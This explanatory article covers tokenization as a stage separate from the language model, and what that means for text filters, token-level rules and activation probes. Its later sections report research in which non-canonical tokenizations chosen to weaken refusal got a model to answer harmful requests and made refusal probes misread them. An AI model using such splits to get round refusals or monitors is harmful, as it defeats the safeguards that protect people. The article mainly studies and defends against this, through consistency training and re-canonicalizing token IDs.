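# Tokenization as a Separate Stage from the Language Model: What It Means for Auditing, Safety Filters and Monitoring

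## How text becomes tokens before the model reads it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with a whole number. The pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. Each token's number is its token ID, and the fixed list of tokens a tokenizer can use is its vocabulary. The model also outputs token IDs, which the same tokenizer turns back into text.

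Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model and usually don't change it afterwards. This matters to people who build or judge safeguards, because different safeguards work on a message at different stages of its conversion. A filter for forbidden words checks characters, the model processes token IDs, and some monitors use the numbers inside the network. These forms of the message usually agree, but where they differ, a safeguard can work as designed and still miss what the model received.

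### Characters, bytes and chunks

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The usual scheme is UTF-8, which 98.5% of all websites use, according to a figure cited in *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025). UTF-8 writes each character as one to four bytes. A plain English letter takes one byte, the Serbian letter Г two, the Devanagari letter अ three, and a typical emoji four.

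Two strings can look the same on a screen but differ in their bytes. The letter "é" can be stored as one character of two bytes, or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent character, which takes three bytes in all. Normalization, the first stage of many tokenizers, removes differences like this one. The Unicode standard for characters defines several forms of normalization: NFC joins letter and accent into one character, NFD separates them, and NFKC does the same as NFC but also replaces variants such as the ligature "ﬁ" with ordinary letters. None of them turns a Cyrillic "а" into the similar-looking Latin "a". Some tokenizers also lowercase the text. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), a guide to a widely used open-source library for language models, gives the example of "HELLO World" becoming "hello world".

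Many well-known tokenizers skip this stage. According to *MoTo* (2026), a proposal for combining several tokenizers in one model, the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and GPT-2 tokenizers apply no Unicode normalization. *MoTo* also notes that normalization can lose information. For these models, the two spellings of "é" remain different inputs, so a filter that normalizes text before matching works on a different string from the one the model's tokenizer encodes.

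Next, in pre-tokenization, the tokenizer cuts the string into rough chunks, mostly words, often with the preceding space attached. Later stages do not join pieces across a chunk boundary, so in most tokenizers "New York" cannot be a single token, however common it is. The rules vary between models. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of models built to isolate the effects of tokenizers, notes that GPT-2's rules split "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the rules of the multilingual model BLOOM do not require this split. It also notes that GPT-4's rules cut "1337" into "133" and "7".

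### Byte-pair encoding

The tokenizer then divides each chunk into entries from its vocabulary. The dominant method is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a compression technique, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. To train a BPE tokenizer, a program starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, joins that pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats.

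The sample code from Sennrich and colleagues uses a tiny training text in which "low" appears 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. Their code also adds a marker at the end of each word, which this example omits to stay short, although that changes some merges. The pair e + s occurs in "newest" and "widest", for a count of 6 + 3 = 9. The pair s + t also has a count of 9, and this example breaks the tie by choosing the pair encountered first, e + s.

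| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The four words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

After four merges, the vocabulary has 14 entries: the ten letters that occur in the text and the four new tokens. The training text has shrunk from 79 tokens to 47. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For example, "lowest", which never occurred in the training text, goes from l o w e s t to l o w es t, then l o w est, then lo w est, and finally low est.

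The method is attractive mainly because a fixed list of pieces can spell words that are not on the list. The developer chooses the number of merges, which largely determines vocabulary size. The 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries, for one that works on bytes alone, to more than 256,000.

The toy tokenizer fails on "lazy" because its training text contains no "a", "z" or "y". Older tokenizers replace any text they cannot encode with a single "unknown" token, so the model does not receive the original text. The tokenizer of Google's T5 model, for example, cannot represent curly braces, which made T5 a poor fit for many programming languages. Most newer tokenizers avoid this problem by starting from bytes. Their vocabularies include all 256 byte values, so they can encode any input. However, a token may then hold only part of a character.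 Firestone and colleagues show that cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer, encodes the three bytes of अ as two tokens, the first of which does not correspond to any character.

WordPiece, the method behind Google's BERT, builds its vocabulary by merging, as BPE does, but chooses the merges that most improve the likelihood of the training text under a simple statistical model. It also encodes words differently from BPE. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) describes how it repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of what remains of the word. For example, "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son", where "##" marks a piece from inside a word.

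*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced Unigram, which instead starts with a large vocabulary. It repeatedly discards the entries whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the training text, but always keeps single characters. Each remaining token has a probability, and the score of a split into tokens $x_1, \dots, x_M$ is the product $p(x_1) \cdots p(x_M)$. The tokenizer normally picks the split with the highest score. It can also choose a lower-scoring split at random, which Kudo used during training to make translation models more robust.

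### Token IDs, special tokens and the chat template

Each vocabulary entry has a numeric ID. In the toy example, let the letters l, o, w, e, r, n, s, t, i, d have the IDs 0 to 9 and the merged tokens es, est, lo, low the IDs 10 to 13. The model then receives "lowest" as 13, 11. The IDs only mark places in the list. The model uses each ID to look up a row in its embedding table, which holds one vector for every vocabulary entry, and does all later computation on vectors.

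Token IDs only have meaning within the tokenizer that assigned them. The tokenizer for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, splits "Hello world" into two tokens with the IDs 9906 and 1917, while GPT-2's tokenizer gives the same two strings the IDs 15496 and 995.

Some vocabulary entries are special tokens, which do not stand for ordinary text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes them as tokens with an assigned meaning, such as the start of a document or the change of speaker in a dialogue. They matter because a chat model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and its own earlier answers as one long sequence, not in separate fields. A chat template is the rule that arranges the messages and the special tokens into that sequence. In Hugging Face's library, the template usually arranges them as text before the stages described above,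 and the tokenizer then converts each special token into its reserved ID.

There is no common standard for these markers. PLaMo 2, a Japanese model, uses one dedicated separator token where OpenAI's earlier ChatML format uses two (*PLaMo 2 Technical Report*, 2025). The experiment in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), on how a message's assigned role affects the flagging of errors, required recording each model's markers separately because the special tokens for the same role differ entirely across model families. Copying a finished prompt, or its token IDs, from one model to another is therefore risky. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), on training one model from the outputs of another, lists the errors this can cause: shifted boundaries between speakers, doubled end markers, and truncated answers that now look complete.

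Special tokens typically bypass pre-tokenization, as Land and Bartolo (2024) note in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of defective vocabulary entries. If a user types the characters that spell a special token, the tokenizer's configuration determines whether they become the special token itself or a sequence of ordinary tokens.

### Through the model and back to text

The network takes the sequence of vectors and computes, layer by layer, a new vector for every position. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. At the last position, the network produces a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks one entry's ID, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

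Decoding only requires the tokenizer to look up the string or bytes for each ID and join them, but it can lose information in two ways. First, software commonly drops the special tokens, which users don't need. Second, a byte-level vocabulary contains fragments of characters, so the model can produce a sequence of fragments that isn't valid text. Firestone and colleagues prove that this is possible with every vocabulary that contains such fragments. Decoders usually replace the invalid bytes with the replacement character, often drawn as a question mark in a black diamond.

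### The encoder and the decoder in symbols

A little notation makes later distinctions easier to state. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, define a tokenizer as a pair of maps. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of characters and $\Sigma^*$ the set of all finite strings of characters. Let $\Delta$ be the vocabulary and $\Delta^*$ the set of all finite token sequences. Then

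$$\tau: \Sigma^* \to \Delta^* \quad \text{(the encoder)}, \qquad \kappa: \Delta^* \to \Sigma^* \quad \text{(the decoder)}.$$

Their definition also covers encoders that choose at random; the usual ones always give the same result for the same text.

A tokenizer is exact if encoding a text and then decoding it always returns the original text, that is, if $\kappa(\tau(\sigma)) = \sigma$ for every text $\sigma$. A tokenizer that converts capitals to lowercase is not exact, since "Lowest" comes back as "lowest". Gastaldi and colleagues show that exactness is the condition under which a model that learns the right probabilities for token sequences also has the right probabilities for texts, whatever those texts are like.

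The canonical tokenization of $\sigma$ is $\tau(\sigma)$, the one sequence that the encoder produces for it. In the toy vocabulary, $\tau(\text{lowest})$ is 13, 11. Eight other sequences, including 12, 2, 11 (lo + w + est), decode to the same word and are its non-canonical tokenizations. Exactness therefore does not hold in the other direction, since decoding 12, 2, 11 and encoding the result gives 13, 11.

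Decoding two token sequences separately and joining the results gives the same bytes as decoding them together, but the same isn't always true of encoding text. For example, the toy encoder turns "lo" into lo and "west" into w + est, but "lowest" into low + est.

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, give an example of the consequences. They prompted GPT-2 with the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model correctly continued it with "one-eyed man is king". They then added a space at the end, which left the prompt looking the same to a human reader. In ordinary text that space is part of the token " one", but here the encoder had to give it a token of its own, and the probability of "one" as the next token fell from 0.98 to 0.0000005.

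### Why the tokenizer is a separate program

Gastaldi and colleagues describe tokenization as the only major step left out of the usual end-to-end training of neural language models. The reasons are practical, mainly sequence length. Using characters or bytes as tokens keeps the vocabulary tiny but makes sequences long, while using whole words requires an enormous vocabulary that still lacks new names.

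Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with different tokenizers, each on about 100 billion tokens. That was roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes, or 4.7 bytes per token, for Gemma-2's. Attention, a central operation in these networks, compares each position with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. The same text is about 4.7 times as long in bytes as in Gemma-2 tokens, so it needs about 22 times as many comparisons. Subword tokens shorten the sequence, and the 256 byte entries in the vocabulary ensure that any input can still be encoded.

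Making a tokenizer also takes little compute. Developers train it on a sample of text that is much smaller than the model's training data and sometimes quite different from it, then freeze it. The vocabulary, merge rules, special tokens and chat template are stored in separate files from the model's weights, so editing those files changes the model's input without changing the weights.

Other developers can reuse a tokenizer's files. Meta's OPT models, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 all use GPT-2's tokenizer. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) accept that reuse is a reasonable default when compatibility with existing systems matters, but they object that teams seldom test whether the old tokenizer suits the new purpose.

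Because the tokenizer is a separate stage, training the model does not correct it. Training adjusts the vector behind each token ID, but it cannot move a token boundary, remove a useless entry or add a missing one. If an odd string was common in the tokenizer's training text but not in the model's, it keeps its vocabulary entry even though the model hardly learns what to do with it. Land and Bartolo looked for these under-trained tokens in many models by testing the most suspicious 2% or so of each vocabulary. In GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model shared a training set, they confirmed 10 of 993 candidates. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo v1.7, which used the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, they confirmed 178 of 993.

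*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured the effect on whole languages. The experiment used 123 models trained with 54 tokenizers, and its main comparison held everything else fixed. It measured how badly each model predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training data always made the model worse at that language, even though the model itself still trained on it. The effect tended to be larger for languages with little model training data. Giving those languages a larger share of the tokenizer's data, either an equal share or one that favoured the smallest languages, made their results even worse. No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 were best for at least one.

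A separate, frozen tokenizer remains the standard arrangement, but researchers have also built models that learn their own token boundaries. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, compared two kinds with ordinary tokenizers in 18 languages. One kind, the H-Net, reads bytes and learns where to place boundaries as part of its training, and the units it forms overlap very little with standard vocabularies. An H-Net needs no preset vocabulary, so a safeguard that checks token IDs would have no fixed list to refer to. The other kind weighs all possible splits of a word, which takes too much computation for large models. The joint models had only two to three million parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the approach would behave at the size of a commercial system.

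### Four places for a safety check

The pipeline offers four points at which a check can read a message.

The earliest point for a check is the text before encoding. Both text filters, which look for words or patterns in a character string, and guard models, which are separate models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, work here. People can easily inspect checks at this point, and the checks do not depend on the main model's vocabulary. But the string is not yet the main model's input. Normalization may still change it, the chat template will surround it with other material, and a guard model encodes it with its own tokenizer, which may split it differently from the main model's.

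After encoding, a check can read the token IDs, including special tokens. These are the exact sequence that the network receives or, on the output side, produces. Rules at this level are brittle in another way. In the toy vocabulary, a rule that looks for 13, 11 finds "lowest" in its canonical form but misses it when it is encoded as 12, 2, 11. The rule also does not work for models with a different tokenizer.

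An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal state, which the network computes from the tokens. It needs no list of words, but it does need access to the network's internals, which outside auditors and most customers of a commercial model lack. The probe also depends on the tokenizer, because the network computes one set of activations per token. If the tokenizer splits a word differently, the probe receives a different number of vectors with different contents.

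The last point is the decoded text, which is what users see and many logs store. Text filters and guard models can check it once it is complete, and a streaming guard classifies it while the response is still being generated. Decoding removes the token boundaries and usually the special tokens. Re-encoding the text produces the canonical tokenization, which may differ from the sequence the model generated.

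## One text, many token sequences, and how the model's behaviour changes

Most texts, like "lowest" in the toy vocabulary, have several tokenizations. With a vocabulary of just eight entries (t, o, k, e, n, to, ken and token), the string "token" has five:

- token
- to + ken
- to + k + e + n
- t + o + ken
- t + o + k + e + n

A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps between neighbouring characters, and a tokenization can cut or not cut at each one. The string therefore has at most $2^{n-1}$ tokenizations, which is 16 for "token". Real vocabularies lack many of the possible pieces, but the number of tokenizations still grows exponentially with length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that its own abstract has more than $10^{267}$ tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary.

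Developers train their models almost exclusively on canonical token sequences, so how a model reacts to non-canonical ones is a side effect of that training. Safety tests that start from text don't measure this reaction, because the tokenizer turns every test prompt into its canonical sequence.

### The probability of a string

A language model assigns probabilities to token sequences. The probability of a string $\sigma$ is the sum over all the sequences that decode to it:

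$$P(\sigma) = \sum_{\delta \in \mathcal{T}(\sigma)} P(\delta), \qquad \mathcal{T}(\sigma) = \{\delta \in \Delta^* : \kappa(\delta) = \sigma\}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a probability of 0.0100 to the single token "token", 0.0002 to the sequence to + ken, and 0.0001 in total to the other three sequences. The probability of the string is the sum, 0.0103. Researchers usually report only the probability of the canonical sequence, 0.0100.

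The sum has exponentially many terms. A program could still compute it efficiently if the probability of each token depended only on the token before it, by moving through the string from left to right and keeping a few running subtotals. But a language model conditions each token on the entire sequence before it, so two ways of splitting the start of a text lead to different probabilities for everything that follows, and the program cannot merge them into one subtotal. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Even finding the single most likely tokenization is NP-hard.

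Estimates from sampling suggest that the canonical term is usually a good substitute for the sum. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) found that leaving out the other terms changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though the gap is larger for texts with long, complex words. Geh and colleagues give examples of large exceptions. For "tongueless", Google's Gemma model puts 52% of the probability on tongue + less and 47% on the canonical split. For the rare word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical split gets only 0.04%, while Hyp + no + patu + rist gets 99.5%.

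These results concern how likely a model is to generate a non-canonical token sequence. They don't show how the model responds when it is given one as input.

### How well models read non-canonical input

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions under different tokenizations to three instruction-tuned models (models trained further on examples of instructions and answers). The random tokenization split canonical tokens into smaller vocabulary entries, and the character-level tokenization used one token per character. The table shows how much of their performance with canonical tokenization the models kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

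| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages somewhat overstate how well the models handle these tokenizations, because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model that only guesses still keeps part of its score. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo-2's score fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with character tokens, which is not far above guessing. Performance generally declined as the tokenizations became finer. Still, it is surprising that models can work at all with token sequences that never appeared in their training.

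On some tasks, the canonical tokenization isn't the best one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was better at counting letters (73.5% against 66.5%) and at choosing the right description of a piece of code (82.9% against 68.6%) when it received the text as single characters. The largest gain came in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 + 000 + 0 and the groups don't line up with thousands and millions. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as 1 + 000 + 000, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

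Robust answers depend on instruction tuning. Models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, produced garbled output after a character-level prompt, though it could still relate to the request. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama model several times, changing one part of the procedure each time. About 79% of the words in its answers were common English words after normal tuning, compared with about 7% when they removed the chat template. A plain question-and-answer template worked as well as the original, but a template around ordinary text with no real instructions did not. The model apparently has to learn that the prompt and the answer are separate turns.

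Zheng and colleagues suggest that models process non-canonically tokenized text as if it were misspelled. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B both repeated a non-canonically tokenized word correctly more than 90% of the time. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but tokenized non-canonically, they scored 48% and 56% respectively, close to chance. On this account, a pretrained model continues in the style of the apparent misspellings, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

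Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared OLMo-2-7B's activations at the end of a programming prompt under canonical and non-canonical tokenizations across the model's training. During pretraining, the difference shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the last layer. Failures on retokenized programming problems dropped early in pretraining and again, sharply, at instruction tuning. The model could solve some problems only from a non-canonical version of the prompt, so the remaining differences do affect what it writes.

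### Larger losses outside English

Most of this evidence is from English, which tokenizers handle unusually well. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test on six kinds of task in 27 languages (*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its canonical accuracy with random tokenizations and 41.0% with character-level ones. The losses were 11.4% and 16.1% for Qwen3-8B, and 9.9% and 20.9% for Gemma-3-12B.

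The losses were larger in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many tokens per word. Similarly, within English, the model was more likely to answer a question incorrectly after retokenization if the question's canonical tokenization was more fragmented. Most of the gap remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only non-canonical sequences within 5% of the canonical length, so longer sequences are not the main reason for it, and the position of the token boundaries matters in itself.

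Their comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, leaving few alternative tokenizations to test. Evaluations of robustness to retokenization therefore provide the least information about some of the languages that tokenizers handle worst.

Size helps a little. Between the 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the average loss on a question-answering task fell from 14.6% to 10.8%.

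### How early layers rebuild words

Models cope with unusual splits because they reassemble words internally. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) randomly split words that are normally a single token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each of the 32 layers of Llama 2, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closest to the vocabulary entry for the whole word. The match became common from about layer 8 and peaked at more than 80% in layer 15. For 93.2% of the words, it occurred in at least one layer.

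They also tested words that the tokenizer always splits, copying the vector from each word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model reproduced 77.4% of these words from at least one layer, even though it had never received such a vector as input. It failed at every layer for the other 22.6%, so the model does not rebuild every word, even in canonical text.

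Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the start of the process more exactly. They paired split words that the model reassembled well with ones it reassembled badly, copied the output of a single component from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how much closer the result came to the successful word. In Llama 2, attention in Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) sends a signal from the earlier piece to the last one. Copying that signal closed 53% of the gap. The feed-forward network in the same layer then combines the signal with the last piece. They found this two-stage structure in twelve models from eight families, always within roughly the first third of the layers.

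How well the model reassembles a split word depends on where the split falls. After ad + vanced, Llama 2 predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after the canonical token for "advanced". After advance + d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", presumably because it treats the final d as the start of "draft" or "diet". The most likely next token was the same as for the canonical form 78% of the time among the best-reassembled fifth of the words, and 24% of the time among the worst fifth.

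Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models use the rebuilt words. They gave three models character-level prompts and subtracted the component of each rebuilt word from the activations. Accuracy dropped substantially when the subtraction started in the early layers and hardly changed when it started late, so the models do rely on the rebuilt words, but only before the later layers. However, the number of words a model rebuilds does not explain the differences in accuracy loss between model families. Qwen2.5-7B rebuilt only a little over half of the words and lost between 2 and 9 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B rebuilt more and lost more than 30 points.

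### When understanding survives and refusal weakens

All these tests measure whether a model understands its input. Safety also depends on whether it refuses harmful requests, and a non-canonical tokenization can make a model less likely to refuse a request it still understands. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) examines why this happens and how to train against it.

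The first tests used harmless sentences and the pretrained OLMo-2-7B. Each test split one token in two and measured how well the model then predicted a fixed continuation. Most of the 526 splits had little effect, and 39% of them made the continuation more likely. A few had large effects. For example, splitting "river" into "riv" + "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" made the continuation about 56 times less likely. A model can therefore do well on average across random tokenizations and still behave very differently on particular ones.

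The safety experiments used the instruction-tuned version of the model and 200 harmful requests kept out of training. None of the requests drew an unsafe response with canonical tokenization, but 40% did when the same text, byte for byte, was given tokenizations selected to weaken refusal.

Wolf and colleagues looked for the cause with two probes that read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They trained the probes on canonical prompts and then left them unchanged. The refusal probe separates harmful from benign prompts. It is called a refusal probe because earlier work found that this position encodes refusal more than harmfulness. The topic probe assigns harmful prompts to one of six topics. The table shows the accuracy of both probes on 63 harmful prompts. The random tokenizations had the same number of extra tokens as the selected ones.

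| Tokenization | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Selected to weaken refusal | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Always guessing the most common topic would give the topic probe an accuracy of 0.35. Splitting the text into smaller tokens therefore weakens both the topic signal and the refusal signal, but the selected tokenizations further weaken only the refusal signal. With these tokenizations, the model retains about as much information about the request's topic as it does with a random split, but the refusal probe classifies about two thirds of the harmful prompts as benign.

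Wolf and colleagues used steering to test whether the model could still refuse the 80 prompts that had drawn unsafe responses. They subtracted the average activations for benign prompts from those for harmful prompts to get a direction associated with refusal, then added it to the activations while the model answered. The model refused 79% of the prompts, and the share of unsafe responses fell to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same size produced no refusals and left 92.5% of responses unsafe. So the later stages that produce a refusal still work, but the retokenized prompt does not trigger them.

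However, steering does not fix the problem. In an earlier run of the experiment, with a faulty prompt template, the same direction also made the model refuse 55% of benign prompts.

### Why training should vary the prompt and leave the answer alone

One remedy is to train on many tokenizations of the same text. Kudo's subword regularization did this for translation models in 2018, and later methods such as BPE-dropout and StochasTok add similar randomness to BPE tokenizers. Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions about where to add the randomness.

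The first concerns the text that the model learns to predict. Let $q(\delta \mid \sigma)$ be the probability that a random tokenizer turns the text $\sigma$ into the sequence $\delta$. The average training loss on token sequences is then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(\delta)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log P(\sigma)] + \mathbb{E}[H(q(\cdot \mid \sigma))] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid \sigma) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \sigma))].$$

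The first term on the right is the loss on the text itself. The second is the entropy of the tokenizer, which measures how unpredictable its splits are. The third, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over splits is from the tokenizer's, and it is zero only if the two match. Training can bring the third term to zero but not the second. If a tokenizer chose among the five splits of "token" with equal probability, the choice of split would add at least $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits to the model's loss, and these bits would have nothing to do with the text. The best possible model would also match the tokenizer's distribution over splits, so it would generate non-canonical tokens itself.

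The second proposition covers the case in which only the prompt varies. Let $z$ be the text of the prompt, $\delta_z$ a random tokenization of it, and $x$ the text of the answer, which keeps its canonical tokenization $\tau(x)$. Then

$$\inf_P \; \mathbb{E}[-\log P(\tau(x) \mid \delta_z)] = H(x \mid z),$$

the same minimum as in ordinary training. No entropy of the tokenizer appears, because once the text of the prompt is known, the way it was split says nothing more about the answer. Training on retokenized prompts thus asks the model to ignore something that is truly irrelevant.

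An experiment with StochasTok, which splits tokens in both prompt and answer, fits the first proposition. At its highest setting, the method reduced unsafe responses to 4.5%, but 42% of the tokens the model wrote were non-canonical. When only the prompt's tokenization varied, that share stayed below 0.1%.

### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues' own method, consistency training, teaches a model to treat a retokenized prompt as it already treats the canonical one. It uses two copies of the model. The reference copy stays frozen and reads the canonical prompt $\delta_0$. The student copy reads a retokenized version $\delta_i$. In the output-based form of the method, the reference writes an answer $y$ of up to 128 tokens, and the loss compares the two copies' next-token probabilities at each position of that answer:

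$$d_i = \sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \delta_0, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid \delta_i, y_{<j})\big).$$

For each prompt, the program samples eight non-canonical tokenizations and trains on the two with the largest $d_i$, together with the canonical one. Including the canonical tokenization keeps the student close to its original behaviour. Using only the two with the largest $d_i$ saves computation and made no detectable difference to robustness. A second form of the method compares activations at the prompt's last token across all layers and doesn't need an answer. Neither form needs safety labels or example answers written by people.

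The main run used 5,600 prompts, 1,547 of them harmful. The table compares the results on OLMo-2-7B with those of other training methods. The "safe prompts" are 250 harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones. The last column gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Training | Unsafe responses | Refusal of safe prompts | GSM8K, points |
|---|---|---|---|
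| None | 0.400 | 0.065 | – |
| Own answers, canonical prompts only | 0.325 | 0.102 | −4.2 |
| StochasTok, low setting | 0.205 | 0.108 | −17.3 |
| Fixed answers, retokenized prompts | 0.020 | 0.235 | −12.8 |
| Consistency, outputs | 0.020 | 0.068 | −3.3 |
| Consistency, activations | 0.038 | 0.064 | −4.7 |

Ordinary training on fixed answers worked just as well against unsafe responses, but it reduced accuracy more. Its high refusal rate comes from a single run, and two repeats gave 0.092 and 0.110. Consistency training also preserved the internal signal. Without retraining, the original refusal probe correctly classified 92% of the selected harmful prompts in the output-based model and 98% in the activation-based one. This matters for activation probes in deployed systems, which face the same shift in activations.

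The method needed several ingredients:

- **Deep retokenization.** The successful runs used prompts with 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical version. With 1.3 times as many, unsafe responses only fell to 0.165.
- **Harmful prompts.** Training on benign prompts alone left the rate at 0.315, although it removed about three quarters of the difference in final-layer activations on harmful prompts. Similar activations are no proof of similar behaviour. Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse almost half of ordinary instructions.
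- **Many different prompts, in the output-based form.** On Llama-3.2-3B, cutting the number of prompts to an eighth and adding more tokenizations of each raised the unsafe rate from 0.022 to 0.206, measured on sampled answers. A variant that compares activations over the prompt's end and the answer showed no such dependence.

Ghosh and Jyothi's results also show that training on varied tokenizations does little by itself to reduce a model's sensitivity to how text is split. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, using 30 tokenizations of each question. Accuracy rose with canonical, random and character-level tokenization, but the relative loss in accuracy from random tokenization was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after it.

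The gains from consistency training are also less certain outside the main model. Unsafe responses fell from 0.320 to 0.005 on Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.385 to 0.095 on Gemma-3-4B, but both smaller models lost more general ability than the main model did. The largest loss was Gemma's 54-point drop on GSM8K after the activation-based form of training. The output-based form raised Llama's refusal rate on safe prompts from 6% to 19%. The trained models resisted misspelled harmful prompts well, which fits the idea that models treat odd tokenizations as misspellings. However, the output-based form made OLMo-2 and Gemma more vulnerable to one attack that changes the text itself.

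The absolute rates depend on the judge, an automated classifier called Llama Guard 3. A human annotator checked 56 responses it had labelled unsafe in the earlier evaluation and agreed that 39 were harmful. A second classifier gave lower rates for every model, but the rates for all the trained models were still below the rate for the untrained one.

### Who can send a non-canonical sequence

Only a caller who controls the token IDs can exploit this weakness. That includes anyone who runs an open-weight model and any customer of a service that accepts token IDs as input. If a service accepts only text and encodes it itself, the model receives the canonical tokenization of that text, so users can't exploit the weakness. For most hosted services, this safeguard takes far less work than retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy.

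A service that has to accept token IDs can decode the sequence to text and encode it again, then either pass on the canonical result or reject any sequence that differs from it. Rejection needs care in multi-turn conversations, because models occasionally generate non-canonical token sequences.

A text-only interface works only if its tokenizer matches the one used in training. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that some developers prune or replace a model's vocabulary after training, to save memory or to support new languages. The model then receives ordinary text split in ways it did not learn from, even though the user did nothing to cause this. After such a change, the developer should repeat the refusal tests as well as the accuracy tests.

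### Dropping the subword vocabulary

A more radical proposal is to remove the subword vocabulary. If the 256 byte values are the only ordinary tokens, every string has exactly one encoding. The probability of a string is then the probability of that encoding, with no others to sum over, and a caller who controls the token IDs cannot choose a different split.

Byte-level models need more computation, mainly because their sequences are several times as long. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) hypothesizes that subword models do better for the same computation because they process more text in each training step. According to *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026), models that predict text from left to right largely overcome the disadvantage of using bytes as they grow, but masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden parts of a text,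 remain substantially worse on bytes even with equal computation.

Some designs keep a separate vector for every byte throughout the network. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reduces the computation this requires with sparse experts, which are sub-networks of which only a few run at a time. Other designs combine bytes into groups inside the model, so that the largest part of the network processes fewer positions. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), going from one byte per group to eight cut that part's share of the computation from 66% to 13% at the smallest scale compared, and from 93% to 60% at the largest.

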